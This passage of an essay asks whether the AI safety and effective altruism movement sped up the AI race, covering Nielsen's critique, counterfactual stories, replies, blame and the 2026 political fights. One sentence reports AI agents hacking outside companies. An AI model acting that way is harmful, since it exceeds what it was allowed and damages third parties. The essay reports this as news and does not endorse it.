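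Berger used Nielsen's example to illustrate how drawing attention to a danger can backfire, but he did not say that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad. He complained that he had not seen effective altruists grapple with this possibility. He also made the point more generally. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who think about humanity's distant future would like to end it, and that ending it is 1,000 times easier than protecting it. That one person could undo the work of all the others, so recruiting more people to think about the future would not make it safer. In Nielsen's example, by contrast, OpenAI's founders do harm despite their good intentions.

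This is second-hand opinion, not evidence, but it carries some weight because Berger helped run the foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million, and had no obvious reason to publicize the possibility that its cause had done harm.

Some evidence also suggests that Yudkowsky unintentionally drew people to the AI laboratories. In 2010 he began writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction, to introduce people to his way of thinking. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a *New York Times* profile, reports that its reporter routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, "somewhat sheepishly", that the book inspired their choice of career. Some of them would surely have gone into AI anyway, because it pays well and interests the kind of people who read such books.

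Nielsen has since made a different charge, about technical safety work rather than warnings. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025), he argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give anyone who had it, whether or not it obeyed them. Someone with an obedient superintelligence could ask it for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Companies can train their own models to refuse such requests, but armies, criminals and careless rivals will train theirs differently. He concludes that making AI obedient doesn't make the world safe but does make AI easier to sell, and the profits pay for more powerful AI.

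Nielsen's main example is learning from human preferences, the training method that helped make ChatGPT a success and so set off a much larger race. He concludes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he has never wanted so badly to be wrong.

The example is a good one because it is easier to show that a polite chatbot brought in money than that a blog post caused someone to found a company. But the argument proves less about extinction. If uncontrolled AI is also a serious danger, as Yudkowsky thinks, work on control might be worth doing even if it speeds up AI development somewhat. Nielsen doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

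In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj compares people who worried about AI to virologists. Scientists were right that viruses are dangerous, but their experiments to make viruses more infectious may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic's origin is still disputed, so the comparison illustrates how warning of a danger could help cause it, but isn't evidence that this happened with AI.

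Yudkowsky agrees that OpenAI's launch did enormous harm, but blames the people who launched it. Still, if the launch was as bad as he says, even a 1% share of responsibility for it could outweigh most of the good his movement has done.

### Whether the money would have come anyway

The most common reply is that deep learning would have attracted the money anyway. Neural networks took off after 2012 for technical reasons that had nothing to do with Yudkowsky. Google researchers invented the transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, in 2017. With such networks available and chips getting cheaper, somebody would have noticed that bigger networks worked better.

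This argument is convincing about whether the race would have happened, but not about when. OpenAI bet on very large language models earlier and more heavily than its richer rivals did, and it released ChatGPT while Google was still hesitating over its chatbots. People in the movement have guessed that their influence brought powerful AI forward by anywhere from six months to more than a decade. Losing six months of safety research would hardly matter, but losing ten years might matter a great deal.

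*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a story on the EA Forum, suggests that even a long delay might not have helped. It imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies slowly develop language models as dull office software, and hardly anyone trains them on human preferences because it costs too much. By the time the companies notice that larger models are more capable, computing is so cheap that training a model as large as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. They then very quickly build far more powerful systems, for which nobody has prepared.

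The author admits that "none of this is evidence". The story does show why it is a mistake to imagine a world without the movement as the same world with more time to prepare. Far fewer people would have been preparing. But the sudden finish depends on chips improving about as fast without the AI boom, which paid for much of that improvement. To get around this, the author has other buyers pay for better chips, and has ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, license its technology to other firms. The author could as easily have written a story in which progress started slowly and stayed slow.

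### Whether it is better to have worried people in charge

Scott Alexander gave the other main reply in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He asks readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one community and went to the same parties. AI safety works like this, he writes, because "the best AI capabilities companies got started by AI safety proponents". He thinks the creation of OpenAI probably did start a race with DeepMind, and says he still hasn't fully worked out what OpenAI's founders were thinking.

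Yet he doubts that the movement should turn against these companies. He argues that shaming them would do the most harm to the companies that respond to criticism, and would help their closest competitors. He asks whether people would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He thinks OpenAI would at least try whatever safety methods existed by then. He made the dates up, and admits that the answer might change if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, since thirty more years could transform alignment research.

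His argument is a stronger case for staying friendly with existing laboratories than for starting new ones. The leading laboratory in 2015 was DeepMind, whose founders also took the danger seriously, so OpenAI did not take the lead from a careless laboratory.

Events since then lend some support to his view, despite his own doubts about it. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all called for slower AI development, after AI agents hacked outside companies. Amodei had been giving similar warnings. The heads of four oil companies would be unlikely to ask for less drilling. Until someone agrees, though, a company gives up very little by asking everyone to slow down.

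A commenter on the EA Forum thread *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* says the OpenAI grant was quite likely "the best grant that OpenPhil has made", judged by the good that would not have happened without it. That claim is hard to defend because nobody can name a decision that Karnofsky changed as an OpenAI director.

Yudkowsky rejects this kind of reply. In the *New York Times* profile he calls OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, then adds, "None of this makes a difference". He thinks that anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods will kill everybody, and that the law should shut all the companies down. Who is in charge doesn't matter if he is right, but it matters a lot if the danger depends partly on how carefully people work, so the strength of the reply depends on how optimistic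 one is about alignment.

### Who deserves blame

People can share the blame for something that would have happened without them, as the campers do, and people whose actions were necessary for a disaster may deserve no blame. A fair judgement depends on what they knew and what else they could have done.

By 2010, Yudkowsky had warned against rival projects, and he knew from his 2008 argument with Legg that Legg did not think anyone would solve safety first. Introducing Legg and Hassabis to a billionaire was therefore a risk by his own reasoning. But nobody could have expected him to foresee that Google would buy DeepMind, that Musk would become alarmed, and that Musk and Altman would respond by founding a competitor. Musk and Altman chose to do that, and they could have spent the money on something else.

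Open Philanthropy could foresee much more when it made its grant in 2017, because OpenAI was already trying to build AGI. The employees who made OpenAI's models more powerful are more responsible still. An effective altruist who gave a tenth of their income to buy bed nets is not responsible. "The movement" is too large and varied to blame as if it were one person. Anyone who holds it responsible for the laboratories should also credit it with much of the research on making AI safe, since many of the people who helped build the laboratories also did that research.

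### The lineage in the arguments of 2026

In September 2026 the origins of the fear of AI became an issue in American politics. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports these attacks and gives Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as an example of the movement's reach. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

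The administration had practical reasons to do so, because it wanted to avoid regulation that might lower AI share prices or help China catch up. Effective altruists are also an easy target, since about 70% of them lean left and some worry about the welfare of shrimp. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before Congress acts on it. The attacks may not be working. In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began.

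A memo that circulated in the White House that month used the lineage as an accusation. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that a political adviser to Trump wrote it from outside the White House. It says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and counts Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It calls his family ties, including his sister's marriage to Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot".

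The ties are real, but the memo exaggerates Amodei's role. He advised Open Philanthropy but did not start any of the movement's main organisations. He says he is not an effective altruist, and his sister Daniela says she doesn't identify with the term. These denials are convenient for their company, which has to deal with a hostile White House, and a little hard to believe given how much of its early staff and money came from the movement.

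Critics on the left use the same history to make nearly the opposite charge. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety* that the movement was creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later coined the name TESCREAL for seven related outlooks, among them transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future should be a top priority). They trace these outlooks to early twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their adherents want AGI because they hope it will bring about a utopia. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) likewise describes the people who warn of extinction as some of the industry's biggest champions.

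The shared ideology helps explain why the same circle produced both builders and critics of AI. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence and later came to fear it, and in both periods he expected it to transform the world. But the seven outlooks differ on practical questions. The label covers both Altman, who runs an AI company, and Yudkowsky, who wants that company closed, so it cannot explain their disagreement.

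Other left-wing critics focus more on money. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that rich people in Silicon Valley embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) finds the movement's excesses much worse than the gloom about AI that Trump dislikes. Peter Singer's reply to the administration, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), cites the $1.4 billion that GiveWell has directed to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. That is a strong defence of the movement's work on poverty, but it has no bearing on whether the movement was right or wise about AI.

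### Too close to restrain the companies

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in November, that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies, and too willing to hand the future to AI, for anyone to rely on it to stop those companies. This criticism would matter even if every warning about AI were true.

A good deal of evidence supports him. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and for years 80,000 Hours encouraged people to take jobs at the leading laboratories. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its IPO to bring the movement billions of dollars. Some of that money may go to groups that are supposed to scrutinise Anthropic. A safety group whose donors hold Anthropic shares has a reason to favour rules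 that Anthropic would accept, even if nobody tells it to.

The scholarly chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* uses the same ties to explain the movement's success. It argues that the movement's closeness to rich donors helped it enter the leading laboratories in the 2010s, and that its presence there helped it reach the mainstream once ChatGPT had made AI famous. So the movement would have found it hard to gain as much influence over the industry while keeping its distance from it.

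But the charge doesn't fit everyone. MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, and Christiano has called for a pause. Williams has a better case against the movement's funders and the organisations hoping for Anthropic money than against the people who have said publicly that the companies should stop.

### From where an idea came from to whether it is true

Where an idea came from does not make it true or false. Yudkowsky plainly means what he says about the danger of superintelligence, but his sincerity does not make the danger real, and superintelligence could be dangerous even if he had invented the fear to raise money. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp avoid judging the idea by its origin. They object to "analytic weaknesses" in talk of superintelligence,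 and a reader can check for these without knowing who first raised the subject.

Origins matter more when people ask to be trusted. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the laboratories were gambling with humanity's survival. Many people saw him as a programmer frightened by his own work. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, objected that Coxon had been close to effective altruism before he worked on large models. He cited a 2022 scholarship of $20,159 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though he admitted that the exact sum was "online gossip". He concluded that a "long-time AGI doomer" had joined the industry and chosen when to speak out.

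If Goertzel has the history right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence that the laboratories are dangerous. To use invented numbers, a researcher with no earlier fear of AI might have a 10% chance of resigning and warning the public if the laboratories were dangerous, and a 2% chance if they were not. A reader who thought it 50% likely that they were dangerous should then move to 83% on hearing of the resignation. For a researcher who was already worried, the chances might be 30% and 20%, and the same reader should move only to 60%. The resignation still raises the reader's estimate, so Coxon's background is a reason to give it less weight but not a reason to think the laboratories are safe.

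Goertzel also doesn't address Coxon's arguments, which anyone can judge without knowing who paid for his studies. By Goertzel's account, Coxon left two months before his shares vested and seems sincere. If a person's past were enough to dismiss their opinion, readers could also dismiss Goertzel's, since he has spent decades trying to build AGI.

Nielsen thinks it "too glib" to explain either side by self-interest. Many people who fear AI have given up fortunes, and people who don't fear it also want to stay alive. He worries more about selection. Researchers who think it wrong to build AGI seldom apply to the companies building it, so agreement inside those companies is weak evidence of who is right. Agreement within the AI safety movement is also weak evidence. Ten people who each came to fear AI through their own experiments would be much better evidence than ten who had all read Yudkowsky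 at nineteen.

This caution is especially important for claims that nobody can test yet, because people can judge them by little except their trust in whoever makes them. But it applies to hopes as much as to fears. Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI". If his influence were enough reason to dismiss the fear that AGI will kill everyone, it would also be enough reason to doubt that OpenAI can build AGI.
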